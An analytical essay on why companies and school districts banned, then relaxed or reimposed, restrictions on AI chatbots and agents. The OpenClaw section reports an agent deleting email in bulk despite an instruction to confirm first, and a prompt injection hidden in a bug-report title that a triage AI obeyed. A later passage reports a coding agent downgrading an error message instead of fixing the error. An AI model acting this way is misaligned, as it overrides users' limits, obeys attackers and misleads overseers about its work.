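An official under this kind of pressure has to act soon, and a ban is usually the quickest option. A network administrator can block a website in an afternoon, and a company can forbid an AI agent without knowing how it works. A conditional rule takes longer because someone must decide which data are sensitive, which staff need the tool and who will check. Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026).

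Fear of blame also encourages bans. Suppose a chatbot saves a firm $50,000 of working time a month and carries a 1% monthly chance of a leak that would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a month, so the firm gains by keeping the chatbot. But the head of security would be blamed for a leak and get no credit for the hours saved, so a ban is better for her. If the leak would cost $10 million, the expected loss rises to $100,000 a month and a ban is better for the firm too. A ban is therefore not necessarily wrong just because the person imposing it wants to protect herself.

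The political scientist Christopher Hood argued in 2011 that officeholders routinely choose policies with blame in mind. The strategies he described include abstinence, or not offering a service that might go wrong, and herding, or doing what similar organisations do so that nobody stands out.

His argument assumes that people punish failure more than they reward success. Oliver James and Peter John tested this in a 2007 study of English local elections, after an official inspectorate had begun publishing performance grades for councils. Ruling parties in the lowest-graded councils lost about six percentage points of the vote as a result, but parties in the best councils made no comparable gain. This supports the assumption about voters, but it doesn't show that officials ban things because voters behave this way. A manager who answers to a chief executive may also face quite different incentives.

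In 2012 Moshe Maor, another political scientist, defined policy overreaction as a policy whose social costs outweigh its benefits. He counted perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, so people with different values can disagree about whether a policy qualifies. In later work he argued that leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, for instance to show resolve. I know of no clean test of these claims, so I rely on a case instead.

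In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu. President Gerald Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports that the vaccine might cause a paralysing nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, faulted officials for deciding more than they had to in the spring, when they could have ordered the vaccine and decided later whether to use it. Their criticism would hold even if the pandemic had come, because it concerns what officials knew at the time.

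The same reasoning can favour a quick ban, because an institution can lift a block on a chatbot but can't recall a leaked file.

### Ten school districts

Institutions also watch one another, and small differences between them can determine whether one ban leads to others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived costs. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do.

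Ten school districts might each ban a tool once a certain number of other districts have, with thresholds running from 0 to 9. The district with a threshold of 0 bans it first, which leads the district with a threshold of 1 to ban it too. Those two bans lead the district with a threshold of 2 to do the same, and so on until all ten have banned the tool.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the ten thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The district with a threshold of 0 still bans the tool, but no other district will act after only one ban, so the process stops. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of bans falls from ten to one. A newspaper would report a nationwide panic in the first case and a single overcautious district in the second, although nine of the ten districts are the same in both.

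Granovetter generalized this. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state that a cascade is complete only if, for every whole number k from zero to one less than the group's size, more than k members have a threshold of k or lower. If ten districts were all keen to ban the tool but each had a threshold of 1, meaning one other district had to act first, none would ban it.

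Macy and Evtushenko also used simulations to test whether the outcome is as fragile as it looks. When they let members occasionally act against their own thresholds, the results became much more predictable. The example shows why. If one of the districts with a threshold of 2 bans the tool early because of something like a local scandal, two districts have acted. The other district with a threshold of 2 follows, and then the rest do.

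Nobody has measured the thresholds of real school districts, and Granovetter's original paper included no empirical test. Most of the large districts that Chalkbeat checked in January 2023 had not followed New York in blocking ChatGPT. The model is still a useful caution for anyone who counts bans as evidence, because if ten districts ban a tool and nine of them are copying the first, the bans reflect only one district's judgement about it.

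### When no rule follows

Many events never produce a rule. Kasperson and colleagues called the weakening of concern "attenuation". Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented hazards in which the public took relatively little interest. Attenuation helps people cope, since nobody can attend to every hazard, but it can also leave a serious one unaddressed.

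Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a report that the editors had tagged as a response. Most of those reports recorded reactions from bystanders, victims or legislators, or comments that a journalist had requested. Only five were official statements that a developer or user of the system volunteered. The editors began tagging responses in 2023 and rely on news coverage, so a company that quietly changed its internal rules would not appear in these counts.

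Some institutions explain the event away by blaming another organisation, which removes the pressure for a new rule. After the news site Futurism accused Sports Illustrated in 2023 of publishing AI-written articles under invented authors' names, a spokesperson for the magazine's publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and promised that humans wrote them. When a hospital's sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

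In other cases attention may fade. Abraham and colleagues found that reported incidents with self-driving cars jumped after the deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Uber had suspended all its autonomous driving, so part of the fall could reflect a real response. News-based counts are also a poor guide, since over 85 months their correlation with the collision reports that California requires from companies was only 0.12.

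Alarm can also last when no one can act on it. Uber could stop its own cars, but no company or regulator could recall deepfake tools whose code thousands of people had copied. Abraham and colleagues found that the risk signal for deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. The signal had fallen significantly after TikTok imposed a rule on its own platform in 2020, but later international declarations and laws had no such effect.

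### Which events take off?

These theories are much better at explaining a ban than predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that only time would show whether their framework could predict which risks would cause controversy. Bryce et al. (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, cite research suggesting that broad news coverage can amplify a risk even without a single triggering event, so watching only for dramatic incidents would miss some alarms.

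An experiment on popular music suggests that some difficulty in predicting which alarming events will attract attention is unavoidable. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported on more than 14,000 visitors to a website of unfamiliar songs. They put some of the visitors into eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the others varied widely. If alarming events behave like songs, the most serious will usually attract attention and the most trivial usually will not, but chance and early reactions will decide much of what happens to the rest.

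The theories are also vague about what kind of rule will follow. The Westfield case led to a police investigation and a promise to educate students, not a ban on image tools. In January 2023, officials in New York and Chicago knew about the same essay-writing chatbot, but only New York blocked it.

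## What did companies do after leaks and scares, and how did the bans end?

Samsung's ban on ChatGPT is the best documented of the corporate bans. In early 2023 the company was already blocking ChatGPT at its workplaces, out of fear that staff would give away confidential information rather than in response to a leak. On March 11 its chip division lifted the block so that employees could keep up with the technology, but told them not to enter anything private. The phone and appliance division kept its block. Within 20 days the chip division had found three leaks, according to Jeong's *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (2023).

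One Samsung employee gave ChatGPT the source code of a faulty program for downloading measurement data from the chip plant and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked for a better version. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with another app and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. Their entries went to OpenAI's servers, where Samsung could not retrieve them, but the reports don't show that anyone else saw the code or the minutes.

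The chip division first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly a thousand English letters, and warned staff that another leak could get the chatbot blocked on the company network. The limit would have stopped someone from pasting in a long program all at once, but not in pieces.

Samsung's widely reported ban came about a month later, in its phone and appliance division. A memo barred generative AI from company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks (Carrier Management, 2023, republishing Bloomberg's report). Samsung asked employees who used chatbots on their own devices not to enter company information, and said it could dismiss those who broke the rules. In a company survey the month before, 65% of respondents had called such services a security risk.

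This division's ban is odd, since Jeong had reported in March that the division still prohibited ChatGPT. It may have relaxed its block in April. More probably, the memo widened an existing rule to cover similar tools, such as Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, and added the threat of dismissal.

Samsung presented the ban as temporary in the memo, and Gordon reported that the company stressed this again in a revised version a few days later. Most of the division's staff still waited about three years.

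### From Gauss to ChatGPT Enterprise

Samsung tried to replace ChatGPT before allowing it again. In June 2023 the chip division announced plans for its own language model, at least as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*. OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4. By December the phone and appliance division was introducing a portal for Gauss, Samsung's own model, and the chip division had a separate tool called DS Assistant.

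More than 60% of software developers in Samsung's phone and appliance division were using the in-house coding assistant by November 2024, Nam reported in *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees* (2024). Other staff wanted the tools that people used outside the company. In October 2024 an umbrella group of four Samsung unions wrote to the chairman, Lee Jae-yong, to ask for "the world's best tools". It argued that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies, could deal with the security risk.

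Samsung then partly relaxed the ban. Farooqui (2025) reported in May that Samsung Electronics and two sister companies, Samsung SDI and Samsung Display, had given some employees access to ChatGPT under separate security rules. Most of these employees worked with AI technologies, and few developed products.

In April and May 2026, 2,500 Samsung employees tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and told the company which they preferred. Samsung announced the result on May 26, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*. Digital Today reported that the phone and appliance division would get outside tools in June, but only for employees who had completed security training. Compulsory training was at least a stronger measure than the chip division's 2023 notice asking people to be careful, which had failed. Samsung has not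 published evidence that the training works.

The division opened all three services on June 12. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reported that staff would keep using Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems. Nine days later OpenAI announced a larger deal to supply ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, an AI agent that writes and tests software, to the division's employees worldwide and to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea. The deal included Korean staff of the chip division, where the leaks had happened.

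### What had changed by 2026?

The original danger remained, because an employee who pastes source code into ChatGPT Enterprise still sends it to a computer that Samsung does not own. But Samsung now has an agreement with the supplier, controls who has an account, and can manage security settings, which makes the code less likely to spread further.

These protections made it possible to lift the ban, but they do not explain why Samsung waited until 2026, because some of them were years old. Before Samsung's memo, OpenAI had announced that it would exclude business subscribers' data from training, and the unions recommended ChatGPT Enterprise 20 months before Samsung adopted it.

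Competitive pressure fits the timing better. In his New Year's address for 2026, Lee called for a complete change in how Samsung worked, and the company justified the rollout by citing the speed of its decisions and its position in global markets. Digital Today reported a view in the industry that Samsung wanted to close an "AI utilisation gap" with its rivals. Song's *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (2026) described the same shift at other Korean conglomerates, whose leaders had begun to call AI a matter of survival. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company announcing a rollout has good reason to present it as ambition rather than an overdue correction. The tools had also become more useful. In 2023 a chatbot could repair code pasted into it. By 2026 an agent could write a program, test it and build an internal tool for someone who couldn't code, so Samsung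 was presumably losing more each year by keeping the ban.

Samsung also had commercial ties to OpenAI. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres. Its sister company Samsung SDS agreed to resell ChatGPT Enterprise to Korean businesses, according to AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026). Selling ChatGPT to other firms while forbidding it to Samsung's own engineers would have been awkward. But none of these reports shows that the chip deal influenced the decision, and Samsung allowed Google's and Anthropic's tools on the same day as OpenAI's.

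The first months of the ban are easy to defend because the chip division had already allowed use with a warning, and three leaks followed in under three weeks. The last year and a half is harder to defend, at least for staff who did not handle chip designs, because a suitable product was on sale and the company needed only two months to test it. Samsung could reply that staff lost little by waiting because they had in-house tools, though the unions evidently disagreed.

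### Banks, Apple and SK Hynix

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup all banned or restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, before Samsung's chip division let anyone use it, so Samsung's leaks cannot have caused the first wave of corporate restrictions. Most banks began with blanket bans for most staff and usually cited data privacy and copyright, according to *Banks must loosen up on ChatGPT use*.

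JPMorgan's restriction, which CNN (2023) described as temporary, came from the bank's normal controls on outside software. In December 2021, JPMorgan had agreed to pay American regulators $200 million because employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal devices without keeping the records that the law requires. Using a chatbot on an outside website raises a similar record-keeping problem. The penalty may have influenced the restriction more than any fear of AI did, but this is a guess.

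The bank then built a substitute called LLM Suite, which it described to staff as a "ChatGPT-like product". Fortune (2024) reported that it had reached about 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees by July 2024. It connects staff to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so employees got much the same technology that the bank had restricted, but inside a system the bank controls. AI News reported 200,000 users within eight months of a launch in summer 2024. CeFPro Connect dated the start of the rollout to 2023 and reported that roughly half of the 250,000 employees with access used it daily. By December 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Viral'* (2025), the bank said that more than 60% of its staff were active users. These are the bank's own figures, but nobody had to sign up, so they are reasonable evidence that many employees had wanted such a tool. They don't show how much work the restriction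 had held up.

JPMorgan, a heavily regulated bank, was giving tens of thousands of people access to outside models almost two years before Samsung's general rollout. This suggests that Samsung could have found a controlled way to use outside models earlier, at least for office work. The comparison is imperfect, since a leaked chip process could help a rival for years and a bank's most sensitive data are of a different kind.

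Apple restricted ChatGPT for some employees in May 2023 and told them not to use Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Apple feared staff would accidentally upload confidential information, but it reported no leak at the company. The restriction came less than three weeks after Samsung's memo. Apple's managers would certainly have heard of that case, but no published evidence shows that they were reacting to it. Inquirer's *Apple restricts use of OpenAI's ChatGPT for employees* (2023) noted that Apple was also developing similar technology, which may have given it another reason to keep its plans from a potential competitor.

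Since November 2025, Apple's employees have had Enchanté, an assistant that looks and works much like ChatGPT but runs only on models that Apple has approved, according to 9to5Mac's *Report details the AI chatbots Apple uses to boost employee productivity*. *Claude at Apple* (2026) quotes the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman as saying that Apple "runs on Anthropic" and keeps custom versions of Claude on its own servers. The same post quotes a commenter who said that Apple had left instruction files for Claude inside a public update of its support app. If so, an approved tool had led to a small leak that blocking ChatGPT would not have prevented.

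SK Hynix, the Korean chipmaker that barred staff from chatbots in 2023, has moved most slowly. Song reported in June 2026 that it still restricted access to general outside agents and relied on internal services that use open-source models. Its chief executive, Kwak No-jeong, said the company was considering ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot and would start with work unrelated to "national core technologies". The Korean government controls the transfer of these technologies abroad, so the company has a reason to be cautious even if no one has leaked anything.

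Of these four companies, only Samsung had a reported accident. The others were applying confidentiality rules that would have covered any new website where employees could paste in documents. The number of bans in 2023 is therefore a poor measure of how strongly companies reacted to demonstrations of AI risk. Alarm about ChatGPT may have sped up some decisions, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of how quickly employees were adopting the tool.

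### How many companies banned chatbots?

The highest figure comes from a BlackBerry survey published in August 2023. BlackBerry, which sells security software, polled 2,000 IT decision-makers in several countries, and 75% said their organisations were considering or implementing bans on ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those, 61% expected the measures to be long-term or permanent.

Cisco's survey, published five months later, found a much lower figure of 27%. The gap is probably due more to the questions than to a change in attitudes. BlackBerry counted organisations that were only considering a ban, whereas Cisco asked whether respondents' organisations had banned generative AI, at least for the time being. Cisco also sells security products, and both companies surveyed people whose job is to protect data, who may describe a limited restriction as a ban.

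In 2026 Cisco reported a steep fall in restrictions, which is the best available evidence of the trend since then, although its figures combine outright bans with limits on data entry. Three of the named companies now give staff some form of access to outside models, which is consistent with that fall. The fall also suggests that the IT managers surveyed in 2023 were bad at predicting how long their own rules would last, although the two surveys covered different people.

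### The OpenClaw bans of 2026

In early 2026 companies began banning a different kind of tool, a free AI agent called OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger developed and released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, run programs and browse the web without waiting for a request.

In late February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, said that OpenClaw had started deleting her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

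Less vivid findings were more worrying for companies. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. An intruder could use one to read the owner's passwords and months of private messages. On January 28, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI system to sort bug reports, and it followed the instruction. This and other weaknesses let the attacker install OpenClaw on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

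The Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun banned the AI agent OpenClaw over security risks, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*. Meta also banned it. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the Korean case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but the report described none. It classed the Meta case as an incident because attackers had already stolen login details and spread malicious software through OpenClaw. An AI system writes these classifications, so the difference between them shouldn't carry much weight.

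These bans had a firmer basis than one alarming story. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in an email or a web page, and the system may carry it out. An OpenClaw agent that manages someone's inbox has all three features by design. Its developers can fix individual flaws, but Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that each permission makes an agent more useful and more dangerous.

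James Wilson, a technology editor at the security programme Risky Business, would use such agents only on an isolated system with strict limits on what could go in and out. Companies could have set this gentler rule for their staff instead of a ban, but they would have had to check every laptop. The program was about three months old and few firms depended on it, so a ban caused little disruption and was probably a proportionate response. Bans will be more disruptive if agents of this kind become ordinary office tools, which O'Reilly expects to happen despite the security risks.

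Companies did not treat all agents this way. OpenAI reported that weekly Codex users in Korea grew by nearly 800% between February 1 and late June 2026. Naver and Kakao had banned OpenClaw around the start of that period, yet Kakao was also working with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT into its own messaging service. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people generalized one algorithm's failure to others unless they learned that the systems had little in common. Corporate buyers seem to have recognized such a difference between Codex and OpenClaw. Codex comes from a supplier that a company can hold to a contract, while OpenClaw is free software that any employee can install. Security staff were not hostile to agents in general either. Goldman cites a survey of 1,200 security professionals by the software company Ivanti in which 77% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI systems acting without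 human oversight.

China's policy was mixed too. Early in 2026 the authorities restricted OpenClaw at state bodies, while some local governments subsidised businesses that built on it. The two positions can be consistent, because a leak from a ministry could do far more damage than one from a start-up. But local officials competing for investment may also have been more willing than the central government to overlook the risk.

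It is unclear whether the bans at Meta, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun are still in force, since a company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a rule about a single program. It is clearer that agents with similar powers have entered large companies through established suppliers. These agents also make mistakes. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reported in August 2026 that one of Samsung's chip design units was working faster with Anthropic's coding agent. Samsung kept using the agent after it once downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error.

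### How long the bans lasted and what replaced them

| Company | Restricted chatbots | Gave staff a company-run tool | Allowed outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | February 2023 | 2023 or 2024 (accounts differ) | Yes, through its own tool |
| Samsung (phones and appliances) | May 2023 | December 2023 | Partly by May 2025, generally from June 2026 |
| Apple | May 2023 | November 2025 for Enchanté | Yes, if Apple has approved them |
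| SK Hynix | 2023 | By June 2026 | Under review in June 2026 |

None of these companies is known to have set an end date when it imposed its restriction, and only Samsung is known to have stated a condition for lifting it. That may be one reason the restrictions lasted so long. New York's schools reversed their ChatGPT ban in four months, but an employee at Samsung or SK Hynix could go three years without general access to an outside chatbot. A company can also maintain a ban more easily than a school district, because it owns the computers, can dismiss people and seldom has to defend its rules in public.

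The companies replaced their bans with conditional use, in which the company chooses the models, manages the accounts and, at Samsung, trains the users first. This was only partly a reversal. In 2023 the companies were objecting to employees typing secrets into personal accounts on a public website, and none of them is known to have since decided that this is acceptable. The bans can be seen as temporary measures until a safer version existed, as Samsung had said its own would be. They often lasted longer than the companies needed, and employees did not necessarily wait. *Banks must loosen up on ChatGPT use* reported that senior risk managers had come to see blocking as untenable, partly because staff were using the tools anyway and partly because the rule deterred new recruits.

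All four companies are very large, and each could afford to build or host its own system. A firm with 30 employees that banned ChatGPT in 2023 had to choose between paying for a business subscription, letting people use the free version, and keeping the ban. There is no comparable record of what such firms chose.

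## Why did schools ban ChatGPT, allow it, and then restrict AI again?

Schools lifted their first chatbot bans much sooner than companies did, but some schools have since imposed stricter ones. New York City's public schools, the largest system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, decided to embrace it that May, and in September 2026 barred nearly 600,000 pupils from using generative AI in class.

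### New York's first block and reversal

The first block came five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Klein's *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools* (2023) quotes a spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, who said that the chatbot gave quick answers but "does not build critical thinking and problem-solving skills". Her claim was a reasonable guess, but nobody had had time to test it.

Surprise probably mattered as much as the danger itself. At the 2026 announcement, State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, recalled Photomath, an app from the late 2010s that solved a photographed problem and wrote out every step. It made algebra homework about as easy to fake as ChatGPT later made essays, yet Brisport said the education department left teachers to deal with it on their own (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor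 Samuels*, 2026). ChatGPT threatened homework in almost every subject at once, and the department acted within weeks.

Critics objected immediately. Andreas Oranje of the Educational Testing Service, which develops exams, told Klein he understood the "knee-jerk reaction" but that schools should design assignments that worked with ChatGPT. Mary Beth Hertz, a teacher in Philadelphia, expected districts to block one new tool after another. She also pointed out that school blocks most affect pupils who have no computer at home.

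Chancellor David Banks had come to agree with much of this by May. Schools had always been able to request access, but he thought the block was still "signaling fear and risk." He was impressed by a Queens middle school where pupils asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate, and he promised teachers a toolkit and a shared collection of examples. Banks offered no evidence that any of this improved learning. The city lifted the block, which it had imposed on a guess about harm, because of testimony from teachers who already liked the tool.

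In October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab with InnovateEDU, an education nonprofit. The lab would serve as a hub for about 15 districts and study topics such as privacy, lesson planning and whether pupils should use ChatGPT for assignments (Klein, *180 Degree Turn*, 2023). But citywide guidance on AI did not appear until March 2026, long after the ban was lifted. In the meantime, software companies added AI features to products that schools already used, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani later said that schools had been operating without central guidance.

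### Other reversals

Several large American school districts blocked ChatGPT around the same time. Brookings, a research institute, listed Fairfax County in Virginia, which cited a federal law on protecting children online, and Seattle, which also blocked six other AI writing sites.

Los Angeles had acted first, in December 2022. By the following August its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was working on a more open policy for reasons of fairness. Children with unfiltered internet at home already benefited from the tools, while those who relied on district devices did not, according to PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom*. The district later let pupils aged 13 and over use AI under supervision once they had completed a lesson on "digital citizenship".

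Walla Walla, a small district in Washington State, also reversed its ban, with less publicity. It blocked ChatGPT in February 2023, then asked 16 teachers to write a policy for using it, according to GovTech's *Walla Walla Schools to Repeal Ban on ChatGPT and Embrace It*. By August the high school was running a ChatGPT workshop for teachers, which Singer described in *How Teachers and Students Think about and Use A.I* (2023). Keith Ross, the district's technology director, told the Whitman Wire that he was "a little bit embarrassed" about the block. But it probably did pupils very little harm and gave the teachers time to prepare.

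New South Wales, Australia, banned ChatGPT in its public schools in January 2023 and then built a replacement, as Samsung and JPMorgan Chase did. The state tried its chatbot, NSWEduChat, in 16 schools in early 2024 and in 50 the next term. All staff got the tool in late 2024, and pupils in Years 5 to 12 were to follow a year later, according to Digital Watch's *NSW expands secure AI platform NSWEduChat across schools*. The chatbot responds to pupils with guiding questions instead of answers, Everingham reported in *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students*.

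South Australia says it was the only Australian state or territory not to ban AI in schools. It began developing a chatbot with Microsoft in 2023 and planned to offer it to all public secondary pupils from the last term of 2025, according to *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025), from the state's Department for Education. New South Wales opened its own tool to pupils in the same term. The ban therefore seems to have made little difference to when most pupils got an approved chatbot, probably because building and testing one took so long. Two states are weak evidence, though, and the comparison leaves out anything South Australian pupils gained from using other tools in the meantime.

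### From a traffic light to a moratorium

New York's guidance of March 2026 sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. Staff could use it to brainstorm or format documents, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel pupils. Almost all pupil use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The city had spent a year writing the guidance with advisers who included industry leaders, and it invited comments until May 8, according to New York City Public Schools (2026).

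A campaign for stricter limits had begun before the guidance existed. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, first addressed Mamdani as mayor-elect. It asked him to stop new contracts for AI products and to suspend those that schools already used, including AI built into the curriculum. In April 2026, protesters took more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026).

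The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, then conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and told principals to stop buying software. Hidalgo's *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (2026), from the civic technology group BetaNYC, rightly credits parents with forcing the change, but it is wrong that the March guidelines "restricted nothing". They prohibited several uses by staff. Parents complained that the guidelines did so little about use by children.

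The moratorium that Mamdani and Samuels announced on September 2 covers classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade and applies to every program in which pupils use generative AI. The city is switching off the AI features of about 38 products, including Amira, a tutor that listens to children read. If a company can't separate the AI from the rest of its product, schools must drop the product. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Parents had asked for a two-year moratorium, but Mamdani preferred one year so that the city could look at the results and extend or amend the rule.

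The exceptions are fairly broad. Pupils with disabilities keep their assistive technology, such as eye-tracking software that lets a pupil with severe cerebral palsy type. Pupils learning English can use translation tools. High-school pupils in career programmes such as computer science may use AI with a teacher present, and all high-school pupils must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

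High schools can also apply to join one of five pilots. Samuels set a weekly limit for each:

| Tool | What pupils do with it | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and find evidence for claims in English classes | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Explain their reasoning in maths, with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos their teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes |
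| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI projects that address problems in their community | One class period |

The high-school rule is stricter than headlines about a ban through eighth grade suggested. The moratorium covers two-thirds of the system's pupils, leaving roughly 300,000 in high school. The pilots have room for at most 50,000 of them, or about one in six, and the city blocks ChatGPT and similar chatbots in every grade. Most high-school pupils without a disability or a language need will therefore use AI at school only if they take a career programme. In 2023, by contrast, any school could request access to ChatGPT.

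### A surprise in Los Angeles

Los Angeles went further on the same day, with much less preparation. Officials told a school board committee that software now blocked generative AI on district devices for all of the district's estimated 378,000 pupils. The board had voted unanimously in June to limit screen time but had set no limits on AI. Senior administrators had added the block on their own authority. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought that the previous year's policy still applied, according to Blume's *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Nick Melvoin, another member, did not object to the block but was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium and thanked the district.

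The Los Angeles rule is stricter than New York's because it covers every grade. It is barely a moratorium, since officials told the committee it would last until further notice, though the district has described it as a measure for the 2026–27 school year. The committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of that year. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the filter does not cover a pupil's own device unless the pupil signs in with a school account.

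### How many others have followed?

Together, the two cities' rules cover nearly a million pupils, about 2% of those in American public schools. In June 2026 the school board in Portland, Oregon, also paused generative AI. Willamette Week (2026) reported that the board would have to approve any AI contract, however small. Virginia La Forte, who led the effort, accused education technology companies of presenting AI as a cure-all while profiting from pupils' data. Some smaller districts in Texas, Minnesota, Kansas, Colorado and Washington State also block or limit chatbots, according to Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026).

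Chicago did not block ChatGPT in January 2023, but it may now go further than either city. About half of the 45 candidates in its November 2026 school board election pledged a three-year ban on AI that would apply to teachers as well as pupils, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026).

Only 1% of districts in CoSN's survey, taken before the two big cities acted, said that they banned AI, so these cases don't show that bans have become normal. State legislatures are busier, though not every bill becomes law. By June, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) had counted 71 bills in 27 states on AI in classroom teaching. MultiState counted 134 in 31 states, probably because it included any bill about AI in education. Seven states had enacted laws on school devices and digital tools, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict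 Student AI Use* (2026). Utah, one of the seven, forbids schools to let AI grade work or make important decisions about a pupil.

### Did 2026 repeat 2023?

No sudden event or single demonstration explains New York's second restriction. It came more than three years after ChatGPT appeared and more than five months after the guidance it replaced. When the city announced the rule, Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon cited an alarming report on OpenAI's models, but the council had called for a pause months earlier.

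Vivid stories still played a part. City Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to an AI program to learn to read. One parent told the campaigner Nicki Petrossi about a five-year-old "who still believes in the Tooth Fairy" and had to interact with chatbots at school, according to Walker's *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (2026). In Los Angeles, a fourth-grade class could use AI to make a cover for a book report on Pippi Longstocking. The resulting images scandalised the school and led the state to push for new safeguards, according to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*.

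These anecdotes differ from a news story about someone else's data leak because many parents had watched their own children use the software. They knew first-hand what it was like, but not how often it did harm. Teachers had a wider view, and many were worried too. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said it made critical thinking harder to develop.

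Worry about screens gave the campaign much of its force. New York State had already banned phones in schools, and the city announced its AI rule together with limits on screen time. In Los Angeles, administrators added the AI block in the spirit of the board's June vote on screens. Brisport's complaint that officials acted too late on phones and social media is reasonable, but the harm people fear from social media comes from hours of unsupervised use, and a maths tutor that a class uses for 20 minutes a week is very different. Social media is a closer comparison for companion chatbots, which New York prohibited outright.

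Distrust of vendors was the other new element. Mamdani said that AI companies existed to make a profit, whatever their products did for children. Los Angeles had its own reasons for distrust. The FBI investigated the contracts for its 2013 plan to give every pupil an iPad, though the investigation ended without charges, according to Education Week (2026). In March 2024 the district launched a custom AI assistant called Ed. That June, AllHere, the start-up that built it, put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors.

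A change of leaders explains part of the city's reversals, since Banks worked for a different mayor. It does not explain the latest one, because Samuels issued both the March guidance and the moratorium. Organised pressure is the better explanation, and Samuels could fairly describe responding to it as listening.

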